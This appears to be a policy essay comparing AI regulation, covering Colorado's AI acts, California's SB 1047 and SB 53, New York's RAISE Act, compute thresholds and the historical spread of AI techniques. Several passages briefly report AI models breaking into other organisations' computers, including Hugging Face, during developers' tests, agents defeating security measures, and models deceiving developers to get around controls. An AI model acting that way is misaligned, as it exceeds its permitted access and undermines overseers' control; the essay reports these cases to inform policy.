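In June 2023 the State Council, China's cabinet, announced that it would begin preparing a comprehensive AI law for the legislature. China still had no such law on 3 November 2026, when Wang Ruomeng, an official at the state planning agency, said the government would speed up work on one, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Wang also promised laws on data, computing power and algorithms, further rules for important applications, and safety standards for the whole life of an AI system.

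The announced plan includes no separate law for the most capable models, and none of the five rules has a compute threshold or a test for dangerous abilities such as hacking. A general law could add these, and Chinese scholars expected in 2023 that it would build on the existing rules rather than replace them. But the legislature would have to pass it, so it may be harder to revise than the agency rules.

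## US laws aimed at uses, models and developers

The United States has no general federal AI law, but several states have written their own AI laws. Colorado's 2024 act applied to uses of AI. California first tried to regulate models based on the computation and cost of their training, then passed a narrower law that also considers the developer's size. New York later passed a similar law.

### Colorado's act on consequential decisions

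Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, applied to any AI system that made a "consequential decision" or was a substantial factor in making one. A decision was consequential if it significantly affected whether, or on what terms, someone could get education, a job, a loan, an essential government service, health care, housing, insurance or legal help. A system was a substantial factor if its output helped someone make the decision and could change the outcome.

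This trigger did not depend on a system's technique or size, and it handled general assistants fairly well. The act excluded software that answers questions in ordinary language, as long as its terms of use prohibited discriminatory or harmful output. But the exclusion ended once the software became a substantial factor in a consequential decision. For example, if a manager asked an exempt chat assistant to rank CVs, and the ranking could affect who got the job, the assistant would have become a "high-risk" system.

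Developers of high-risk systems had to tell customers about known risks and limitations. Developers and the organisations that used the systems had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. An employer using such a system had to run a risk-management programme, assess the system's impact every year and tell applicants about the system. It also had to give rejected applicants reasons, a chance to correct wrong data and, where feasible, an appeal to a human. Employers with fewer than 50 staff were exempt from some of these duties if they did not train the system on their own data.

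The act never took effect. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged it in federal court. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April. On 14 May Polis signed a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, which will apply from 1 January 2027 unless xAI's case delays it.

The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers "automated decision-making technology" used to "materially influence" a consequential decision. It expressly protects job applicants and employees, and excludes uses such as identity checks against fraud. Its scope is narrower than before, but the trigger is still a decision about a person. The duties changed much more than the scope. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that legislators dropped the duty to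 prevent algorithmic discrimination, and Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) adds that they dropped the impact assessments. Notices, record-keeping and human review remain, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*.

Language models improved enormously between the two laws, but that gave legislators little reason to rewrite the trigger. They retreated because of the cost of compliance, which would have fallen on employers, lenders, landlords and hospitals across the state, all of whom could complain. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that rules on uses in general also hurt developers indirectly, because the paperwork discourages customers from adopting AI. An employer who discriminates with software in Colorado still breaks older civil-rights law, although a rejected applicant may find discrimination harder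 to prove without the impact assessments.

### SB 1047 and Newsom's veto

California's Senate Bill 1047 would have applied to models regardless of their use. Until 2027, it would have covered a model if training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. It would also have covered a fine-tuned version of such a model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The original developer would have remained responsible for copies with less fine-tuning, which the bill classed as derivatives.

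Legislators added the $100 million test after critics objected that the bill would cover more and more ordinary models as computation got cheaper. The test raises the effective threshold as prices fall. Suppose an hour on a leading chip costs $2 and yields 1.4 × 10^18 useful operations. Training with 10^26 operations then costs about $143 million, so the bill covers the model. If the price falls to $1 an hour, the same training costs about $71 million and the bill no longer applies. A developer would have to use more than 1.4 × 10^26 operations to exceed $100 million.

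The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* would have let a state agency reset the compute thresholds by regulation from 2027. If the agency did nothing, the original definition would have stayed in force.

Developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut their models down, and hire an outside auditor every year. They would also have had to take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and the state's attorney general could have sued those that did not.

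Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected in his veto message that it ignored whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments", made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He said it would impose strict standards on even basic functions if a large model performed them. He also warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security.

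Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied that Newsom was criticising it both for going too far and for not going far enough. Wiener also said the veto left companies building extremely powerful technology with no binding restrictions. On deployment, the bill's defenders argued that a person who asks a chat assistant for help with a biological weapon uses the same product, in the same way, as a student who asks about chemistry homework. They also argued that no hospital or power station has to be involved, and that only the developer can test for the dangerous ability before release.

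Newsom's point about small models gained support in the month of his veto, when OpenAI released o1-mini, a small reasoning model that did better than many of the leading models at mathematics and programming. Ball and Ramakrishnan think SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it. Later events weakened the argument about deployment. In 2026, models broke into other organisations' computers during their developers' own tests.

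### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

A year after the veto, Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, also by Wiener, and it took effect in January 2026. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law.

| Law or bill | Threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million, or enough fine-tuning of such a model | Vetoed in 2024 |
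| SB 53 | Frontier model: more than 10^26 operations. Large frontier developer: has trained or begun to train such a model, and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year | In force |
| RAISE Act, as first passed | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, or a model distilled from one at a cost above $5 million. The developer must have spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models | Amended before taking effect |
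| RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 operations, and developer's revenue above $500 million | Due in January 2027 |

SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to publish a report on each new model before releasing it. Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, and send the state summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. The law therefore covers some dangers that arise before any sale. Developers must report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The amended RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

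Legislators dropped independent audits from SB 53 to win over opponents. They had also added a $100 million revenue test to spare start-ups, according to a California Assembly analysis, and later raised the threshold. Illinois has since passed a broadly similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most demanding state proposals failed, while modest ones that resemble the companies' existing practice became law.

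When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, state officials said the break-in did not meet SB 53's threshold for a mandatory report, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). An incident generally has to cause death, injury or a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or more than $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

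SB 1047 would have required reports of incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including a model doing something no user had requested. The Hugging Face break-in fits that description better, although OpenAI could have disputed whether it increased the risk of mass casualties. Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have accepted the original bill.

Newsom has moved towards that view. In his September *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), he cited AI agents that had defeated companies' security measures and told state agencies to propose stronger rules. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the order as reviving parts of the vetoed bill. The proposals, published on 18 November and summarised in his office's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), include state safety standards,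 independent testing throughout training and deployment, and power to order an emergency shutdown. The state could also limit the use of AI to design its own successors. None of these measures would depend on a system being deployed in a high-risk setting, a condition Newsom wanted in 2024.

### The case for regulating uses

Wang and colleagues give the best general argument for Colorado's choice of target. Decisions about tenants and borrowers should all be fair and open to challenge, so one set of duties can cover the software used in them, but the uses of a general-purpose model share no such aim. A rule that must apply both when the model writes a bedtime story and when it drafts a contract has to leave out most of what makes either use risky, which makes it "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

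Some bills combine rules for both kinds of system and fit neither. Wang and colleagues cite the unamended RAISE Act, which defined AI broadly enough to include a credit-scoring program but had provisions on stolen weights that were plainly meant for large generative models. A New Mexico bill had the opposite problem, because it would have required disclosure of the "factors in the data" behind an output. A lender can list the factors in a credit model, such as income and past defaults, but nobody can produce a useful list for a chat assistant.

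They also want regulators to consider every step needed for a harm to occur, and to strengthen limits outside the AI system. For biological weapons, for example, the government could require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. These checks work whether the buyer got the design from a language model, a textbook or a colleague, and they do not go out of date when developers change their training methods.

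SB 53 can be criticised as shallow because it mainly requires developers to write and follow their own safety plans. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) defends this as a way to gather evidence. If officials write detailed rules too early, they may entrench bad ones, but if they wait, they may leave people unprotected. Under SB 53, companies that understand the technology choose their own precautions and disclose their reasons, and the state can check their claims. This is a fair defence of a first law if the disclosures include the incidents officials most need to know about, but the Hugging Face case suggests that they may not.

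The strongest objection to regulating only uses is that some harm happens before anyone puts a model to use. No customer had deployed the models that broke into Hugging Face. A thief could steal a model's weights before its release, and would be unlikely to follow rules on uses such as hiring or lending. Checks on DNA orders would help in some of these cases, but no single check of that kind covers everything a very capable model might do.

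### The case for regulating developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that frontier models may be dangerous before release, but they would regulate the companies that develop them rather than the models. They compare this to finance, where American regulators have long supervised banks and insurers as institutions because risky products change too quickly to regulate one at a time. Five to ten American firms develop the most advanced models, so a regulator could get to know each of them.

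A rule for companies can also cover risks that a regulator could miss by looking only at finished models. An employee might sabotage the systems that monitor a model, or leak a new training method that would let others build an equally capable one. A company might combine several modest models with tools and extra computing power to make a system more dangerous than any of its parts.

The proposal does not cover narrow systems such as face recognition, and Ball and Ramakrishnan allow some role for rules about uses and models. Their disagreement with Wang and colleagues is therefore partly about which harms matter. Wang and colleagues mostly discuss discrimination, privacy and bad advice, which depend on context. Ball and Ramakrishnan are concerned with cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that deceive their developers, whose danger depends more on what the model can do. Both groups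 think training compute is often a poor proxy for risk.

The main weakness of a rule for large developers is that a small company can also build or adapt a dangerous model. It may do so cheaply through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The original RAISE Act addressed this with a much lower cost threshold for distilled models. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature acknowledges that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require new legislation.

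SB 53 measures a developer's size by revenue, while Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest a threshold of at least $1 billion a year in research and development spending. A spending test avoids a gap in SB 53. A laboratory that raised several billion dollars from investors and sold nothing could train a frontier model without becoming a large developer under the law. It would have to report incidents but would not need a safety framework.

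### Claude models below 10^26 operations

A compute threshold is meant to be easy to apply, but it still requires deciding what to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that developers once spent about 99% of training compute on pretraining. By 2025, industry observers put the share spent on later stages, such as reinforcement learning, at 10 to 20%.

SB 53 counts the computation used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. If a company uses 8.5 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.05 × 10^26 and the law applies, although neither stage alone would reach the threshold. The definition does not mention computation for failed runs or for generating training data, both of which Ball and Ramakrishnan list as matters for dispute. It also leaves out the computation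 a finished model uses to work through a problem, although this computation can greatly improve the model's answers.

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders had typically overestimated the figures. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays a clarification from Anthropic that the total includes reinforcement learning. The company was therefore counting in roughly the same way as SB 53, and these models remain below the threshold even when later training is included.

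If so, most of the Claude models released in 2026 are not frontier models under SB 53. Anthropic did not have to publish the required report before releasing them, and it would not have to report an incident involving one of them, however serious. Anthropic publishes long safety reports on its models anyway, but a company less interested in safety could release an equally capable model and publish nothing.

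Anthropic as a company could still be subject to the law, because training a single frontier model makes a company a frontier developer. Kaplan's statement covers most of the models, but not all. A commenter on backslashN's post thinks the exceptions could be Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable models, and probably Opus 5.5. The law's main duties apply to a developer's frontier models, so they could cover Mythos but not a cheaper model released the same month. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger would instead cover the company's work as a whole.

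Better training methods are the most likely reason capable models now need so little compute. Patel and Han's results for small models imply that training became about 1.9 times more efficient each year, on average, between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, in under two years developers could use fewer than 10^26 operations to match a model that needs 3 × 10^26 today. The commenter on backslashN's post guesses that the first version of Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and that newer methods have since made training about three times more efficient. If both guesses are right, a developer could now match that model with about 10^26 operations.

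A rule aimed at models can become outdated when techniques change, as the 2020 export control did when image Transformers arrived. A Claude model can fall outside SB 53 even if its architecture stays the same, because its developer has found a more efficient way to train it.

Carnegie Endowment (2025) had warned that efficiency gains could put riskier models below the threshold. It noted that the threshold already excluded DeepSeek's models, which American government tests had found much easier to hijack than comparable American ones. From 2027, the California Department of Technology must review the threshold every year, but it can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to pass.

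*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), which defends the idea, proposes using compute only as a first filter to decide which models deserve a closer look, and leaving decisions about safeguards to tests and risk assessments. Such a filter can raise many false alarms and still be useful, since a harmless model needs only a brief check. It is much less useful if it misses capable models, because nobody then examines them. By that standard, the Claude disclosure is a serious problem for the 10^26 threshold, even though the most powerful models probably remain above it.

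California could cover more of these models by lowering its threshold to 10^25 operations, the figure in the EU's AI Act, but the number of covered models would grow quickly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and that between 45 and 148 will exceed 10^26. Judging by the Claude figures, these forecasts may be too high, since some developers need less compute than outsiders assumed. Even so, a regulator could have over a hundred models to examine, many of them well behind the frontier by then.

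Kumar and Manning also consider a moving threshold that would cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. It would add about 14 to 16 models a year, which is manageable, but companies would need to know the size of a competitor's largest run to work out whether the law applied to them. It would also exclude models with last year's most dangerous abilities once they could be trained with little enough compute, although the abilities would be no less dangerous.

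### The federal position in December 2026

The federal government has so far relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, November 2026). On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

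These commitments apply to companies, much as Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend, so Anthropic cannot exempt a model on the grounds that it took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. But the accord covers only the companies that signed it, and even for them it is voluntary.

Several proposals in Congress would set binding rules. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in September 2025 that would require developers to submit models trained with more than 10^26 operations to a federal testing programme before release. Developers who refused would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill would give the government much stronger powers than SB 53 does, but it uses the same threshold, so it would miss the same Claude models.

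In October 2026 Politico published a draft AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined stronger legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories, and would let the government block risky training as well as releases. Bills that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

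A federal law may also override state laws, which is called pre-emption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. In an executive order that December, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and criticised Colorado's act by name. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but it can make one harder to defend. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler lists the order among the complications Colorado's act faced in the months before it was repealed.

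Companies have a reasonable case for a single national rule, since a developer cannot easily train a different model for each state. Its effect would depend on whether it covers as much as the state laws it replaces. If Congress regulated only models trained with more than 10^26 operations and barred states from regulating frontier AI, no state could set a lower threshold. Anthropic's draft would have overridden some state laws. After safety advocates objected, the company said the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

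## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The American, European and Chinese laws are all based on assumptions about how AI techniques spread. The table compares the five techniques. "First clear general use" means the first time a technique plainly worked on tasks unlike the one its developers built it for.

| Technique | First use | First clear general use | Years between | What changed in between | Published expectation |
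|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks | Reading postcodes, 1989 | Sorting web photographs, 2012 | 23 | Labelled data and graphics chips | Yes, from 1989, with no date |
| Attention | Translation, 2014 | Images and protein structures, 2020 | 6 | A new idea (dropping recurrence), then data and compute | Yes, in 2017, for images, audio and video |
| Next-word prediction | Speech recognition, early 1970s | Many tasks with one model (GPT-3), 2020 | Nearly 50 | Neural networks, the Transformer, web text and compute | In theory, by 2006, but not which abilities or when |
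| Reinforcement learning with neural networks | Atari games, 2013 | Chat assistants, 2022 | 9 | Pretrained language models, and rewards learned from people's choices | Yes, as a broad aim, by 2015 |
| Training on code | Completing short Python programs, 2021 | Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, 2026 | 5 | General gains in code, reasoning and autonomy | Yes, in 2021, for finding vulnerabilities, with no date |

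The delays depend heavily on the dates chosen, so an average of the five would mean very little. Convolutional networks could recognise faces and spoken words by 1998, so if a second application is enough to count as general, their delay is nine years at most. Counting from 1980, when Kunihiko Fukushima published a network with a similar layout, to 2012 would make it 32 years. For next-word prediction, the delay is 69 years from Claude Shannon's guessing experiments but only two from OpenAI's first GPT model in 2018. Arthur Samuel described a draughts program that learned from its own games in 1959, so reinforcement learning could have a delay of 63 years.

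The time between public evidence of a new ability and its arrival in a working product is more useful to regulators. Facebook researchers presented DeepFace less than two years after AlexNet. ChatGPT came out about two and a half years after GPT-3 and three years after OpenAI first trained GPT-2 on human preferences. Published results gave outsiders at most about a month's warning of Mythos Preview's exploits. Four cases are too few to establish a trend, but the warning was shortest where the ability appeared in a general-purpose model.

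### New products and new abilities

Convolutional networks spread almost entirely through retraining. Attention spread to images and proteins in the same way, and game-playing algorithms also spread to new uses through retraining. In all these cases, the people who trained the new model knew what it was for, so a regulator could have asked them.

GPT-3 learned to translate and Mythos Preview learned to write exploits, though their developers had trained both models for broader purposes. The developers had to test the models to find out what they could do.

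Some techniques spread in both ways. The Transformer had to be retrained for images, but it is also the architecture of the language models that acquired unplanned abilities. PPO moved from simulated robots to language models through retraining, and then changed how well those models did thousands of different jobs. It therefore makes more sense to classify episodes of spread than techniques, and a law that suits one episode may not suit another.

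### Techniques that stayed narrow

All five techniques became general, so studying them alone cannot show how to recognise such a technique early. Comparing them with techniques that impressed people but stayed narrow is a useful check.

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The paper *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) describes a machine with 480 specialised chips, each able to search at least two million positions a second. Each chip contained an eight by eight array of logic representing the chessboard, and circuits that scored a position on about 8,000 features, such as trapped pieces and the safety of the king.

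The Deep Blue team could change the weight of a feature, but adding one meant making a new chip. An earlier version of the hardware could not recognise bishops of opposite colours, which make a draw much more likely. The engineers worked around this in software, which slowed the machine and caused errors in its search. After losing to Kasparov in 1996, they designed a new chip, partly to fix weaknesses they had seen in those games.

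Some of Deep Blue's search methods would work for other board games, but a draughts machine would have needed new chips and features. IBM retired Deep Blue within months of the match, according to AI Business' *25 Years Ago Today*. Its narrowness did not surprise specialists. In Live Science's *What Is Intelligence?*, the historian Thomas Haigh says it was clear by the 1970s that the techniques behind strong chess programs had nothing to do with general intelligence.

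Expert systems were more adaptable. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, which used several hundred hand-written rules to recommend antibiotics. They later removed the medical rules and reused the reasoning program for other jobs, such as interpreting lung tests. But specialists had to write new rules for each job and keep them up to date. Digital Equipment Corporation's XCON, which worked out the parts needed for a computer order, grew to thousands of rules, and its engineers expected to change about half of them every year.

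IBM's Watson is a harder case, because it did learn from data. It beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 by combining many methods for proposing and scoring short answers. In the interview *5 Q's for Murray Campbell* (New, 2016), Campbell, a member of the Deep Blue team, gave Watson's use in cancer care as an example of AI's progress in the real world. Around that time, the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas was giving up on its Watson project after spending about $62 million. IBM sold much of its health data business in 2022.

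Watson needed many examples with clear answers to learn the quiz, and IBM had thousands of old questions with short, agreed answers to train it on. Watson lacked such examples for cancer treatment, because doctors may disagree about the best treatment and it can take years to find out who was right.

Unlike Deep Blue and the expert systems, the five successful techniques could be adapted to new jobs mainly by supplying new data or a new reward. Those jobs also had enough data, or an easy enough way to score results, unlike Watson's. Checking for these two conditions would have helped a regulator, but only partly. In 2008, convolutional networks met the first condition but not the second for ordinary photographs, because hardly anyone had a large enough labelled collection. Support vector machines also learned from data and had many uses, but no single trained model became general.

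The failures also make the last column of the table less impressive. IBM expected Watson to have wide uses, and in 1982 the Japanese government began a ten-year programme to build a new generation of computers around logical reasoning. The programme had little commercial effect. Inventors and their sponsors often predict that a technique will be widely useful, so their predictions are weak evidence that it will be. Campbell made a better prediction in his interview with New, where he called machine learning the most important change since 1997. He was right about the broad method, though his example from cancer care turned out badly.

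### Measuring how widely methods spread

Job advertisements are one alternative to inventors' predictions. Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis (2022), in *Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology?*, analysed 202 million American job postings from January 2010 to October 2019. They compared 21 technologies that the consultancy Gartner had listed as emerging, using four measures:

1. how evenly postings that mention the technology are spread across industries;
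2. how many of those postings are for research jobs;
3. what share of the postings are for research jobs;
4. how evenly the research postings are spread across industries.

They measured evenness with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every industry has the same share and close to 1 if one industry has everything.

In 2019 machine learning had the most research job postings, spread across many industries. Cloud computing, robotics and telecommunications were also widespread, but only machine learning had more than 10% of its postings for research jobs. Blockchain, 3D printing and nanotechnology did worse, although other writers had called them general-purpose technologies. Unlike inventors' predictions, the method can therefore separate some real candidates from fashionable ones.

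But it would not have given much warning. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that machine learning would not have looked like a general-purpose technology in 2010, and they link the change to the commercial opportunities that became apparent after the 2012 ImageNet contest. Their measures did predict patenting five years later, even after controlling for earlier patents, so they provide a signal earlier than patents do but later than research papers.

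The categories are also too broad for a rule about methods. A posting that asks for machine learning could involve a convolutional network or a much simpler statistical model. Job postings can show that companies are retraining a technique for new purposes, because they need to hire people to do it. They are much less likely to show new uses of a finished model, because a manager can paste forty CVs into a chat assistant without hiring anyone to adapt it.

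*GPTs are GPTs* (2023) used a method better suited to finished models. People and GPT-4 judged which tasks in each occupation a language model could affect, and found such tasks in a wide range of occupations. This measures potential rather than actual use. *Position* (2023) objected that language models were not a single technology. It also warned that they work best on material like their training data, which could limit their usefulness to smaller communities and languages. The first objection is mostly about definitions, but the second is a good reason to check actual use, since a task that looks easy in English may be much harder in a language with little text on the web.

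Bibliometric studies, which analyse large collections of research papers, show how far AI has spread in science. *From inference to prediction* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Hajkowicz and colleagues, which found that AI had reached more than 98% of 333 research fields by 2021. Because nearly every field now counts, this measure can no longer separate fields that rely on AI from those that have only tried it. Newer studies look at individual techniques or at how researchers write about them. *From inference to prediction* examines whether deep learning has displaced methods that are easier to interpret. *A Dynamical Cartography of the Epistemic Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence in Neuroscience* (2025) uses a language model to map neuroscience papers from 1970 to 2020, and treats the spread of terms such as "benchmark" and "training data" as part of what makes a method generic. Regulators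 could eventually use studies like these to see which techniques are moving between fields, but only after researchers have published the work.

### What experts expected

Expert surveys collect forecast dates for specific tasks, so their accuracy can be checked. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports forecasts for 32 milestones from 352 machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2016. Their forecasts implied that about nine milestones would be reached by February 2023, and Levermore (2023) judged that ten had been.

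Levermore also calculated a Brier score, the average squared gap between each probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21, which is only modestly better. When Levermore randomly shuffled their dates among the tasks, the score worsened to 0.31, so the researchers had some idea of which tasks would come first. *Through a Glass Darkly*, an essay in Asterisk, also concluded that the researchers' overall view of the pace of progress had been "just right".

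The totals do not show the large errors in both directions. Progress was faster than expected in text and programming, and slower in games and robotics. The largest errors appeared later, in mathematics. The table also includes two forecasts from 2,778 researchers surveyed in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024).

| Task | Year of survey | Even chance by | What happened |
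|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2016 | 2019 | Feasible by February 2023 |
| Win at the video game Angry Birds | 2016 | 2020 | Not done by February 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as a person | 2016 | 2022 | Not done by February 2023 |
| Write good Python code | 2016 | 2026 | Done by February 2023 |
| Prove theorems fit for a top journal | 2016 | 2066 | Done by 2026 |
| Prove theorems fit for a top journal | 2023 | 2045 | Done by 2026 |
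| Solve a famous open problem in mathematics | 2023 | 2050 | Done in 2026 |

The last row refers to problems such as the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the one on the equations of fluid flow, as Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?*. The date the researchers had given three years earlier was therefore about 24 years too late.

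People with a record of accurate forecasting did no better on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews a 2022 tournament between subject experts and "superforecasters", people who had predicted other events unusually well. Experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave it 2.3%. AI did reach that standard by then. The same forecasters were too optimistic about green hydrogen and carbon capture, so they were not cautious about all technology. Across the tournament's questions, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple program that extended the existing trend.

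The wording of a forecasting question can matter as much as the forecast. Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* reports that a panel of experts gave a median 20.4% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030. But the question counts a problem as solved only once the Clay Institute recognizes the solution, at least two years after publication. Some forecasters may have given low answers because of this rule. A regulator who used such a forecast to decide when to act could mistake a delay in official recognition for a delay in AI progress.

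Forecasts of generality have been less consistent. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a survey from 2019, the year GPT-2 came out. Researchers gave an even chance that AI would write a bestselling novel by 2034, compared with 2059 in the 2016 survey. But among people surveyed in both years, the forecast for machines that outperform people at everything moved from 2062 to 2076. They had noticed that language models were improving but did not treat this as progress towards general ability.

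The 2023 survey shows how unreliable such answers can be. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined answer was 2047. They asked others when machines could do the same for every occupation, and the answer was 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two dates should be close together.

The 2016 list was also limited in ways that better forecasters could not have fixed. Its 32 tasks include folding laundry and assembling LEGO but not breaking into a computer. Forecasters were asked about each task separately, so nobody had to estimate whether one model would write code, answer questions and write a good school essay. Surveys can help regulators prepare for abilities they have already thought of, but regulators need to test the models to find others.

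### How each kind of rule would have worked

The next table shows how each kind of rule would have worked if it had been in force from the beginning. The rules on uses cover face data, hiring and computer crime, and the rules on methods name the technique. The rule on models applies above 10^26 operations unless the table gives another test. The rule on developers is Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion spending test. Each cell shows whether and when the rule would have covered the new capability, followed by a rough judgement of how many harmless systems it would also have covered.

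| Technique and new capability | Rule on uses | Rule on methods | Rule on models | Rule on developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks: recognising faces | Yes, once a company collected face data. Few harmless systems | Yes, from 1989. Most image-recognition software | No. None at the time | No. None at the time |
| Attention: predicting protein structures | No, unless it listed biological research. Many ordinary laboratories if so | Yes, from 2014. Translators, image sorters and most language models | No. None at the time | Unclear in 2020. Few |
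| Next-word prediction: ranking job applicants | Yes, once an employer did it. Few | Yes, from the 1970s. Dictation software and phone keyboards | GPT-3: no at 10^26, yes at 10^23. Few then, many now | Probably not in 2020, but yes later. Few |
| Reinforcement learning: chat assistants | Only for listed jobs such as hiring. Few | Yes, from 2013. Game players and simulated robots | Not the first ones. Few | Probably not at first, but yes later. Few |
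| Training on code: breaking into computers | Only after an attack. Almost none | Yes, from 2021. Every coding assistant | Before release, with a test for hacking ability; probably at 10^26 too. Few | Yes, before release. Few |

Rules on methods have the best coverage in the table, but they would also have been the most burdensome. To cover face recognition in advance, legislators would have had to regulate cheque readers for more than twenty years. In practice, drafters narrow such rules to avoid this, and engineers can then work around them, as they could with the 2020 export control. The coverage also depends on drafters having named the right technique, and a legislator choosing in 1985 might well have named expert systems.

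A threshold of 10^26 operations would have excluded nearly all of these developments when they first appeared. The EU's test for a general-purpose model uses a lower figure, 10^23 operations, which would have covered GPT-3 in 2020. But the Commission chose that figure in 2025, when it already knew which models had turned out to be general, whereas anyone setting a threshold in 2019 would have had to guess.

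Rules on developers that spend heavily would have covered few harmless systems, because few companies spend that much. They would also have missed Clearview and probably OpenAI in 2020. Such rules work best when only a very large company can build a capability, and less well before that stage or after the capability becomes cheap to build.

Rules on uses would have applied later than rules on methods in most rows of the table, but they would have covered far fewer harmless systems. Regulators lose little by waiting until a method is used for face recognition or hiring. The delay matters most for the case in the last row.

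### From ChatGPT's release to binding duties

A rule can also come late because it takes time to write. After OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, China and the EU took very different amounts of time to impose duties on systems like it.

| Duties | In force | Months after ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|---|
| China: synthetic-media rule, including chatbots | January 2023 | 1 |
| China: generative-AI rule | August 2023 | 8½ |
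| EU: general-purpose models | August 2025 | 32 |
| EU: the Commission's power to fine providers of those models | August 2026 | 44 |
| EU: general-purpose models released before August 2025 | August 2027 | 56 |
| EU: high-risk uses such as hiring | December 2027 | 60 |

By the most natural comparison, 8½ months against 32, China was almost four times as fast. The one-month figure is partly luck, because regulators had written that rule mainly for deepfakes. The 8½-month figure, however, may understate China's speed, because most Chinese users got access to a chatbot like ChatGPT only after the generative-AI rule took effect. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, and the Chinese company Baidu opened its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to the general public about two weeks after the rule took effect.

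The table also understates how protected Europe was. At the end of March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked the service there for about a month. The authority used the EU's general data-protection law, which legislators had passed in 2016 without language models in mind. It could act before China had its generative-AI rule because the law covers personal data regardless of the technique used to process them.

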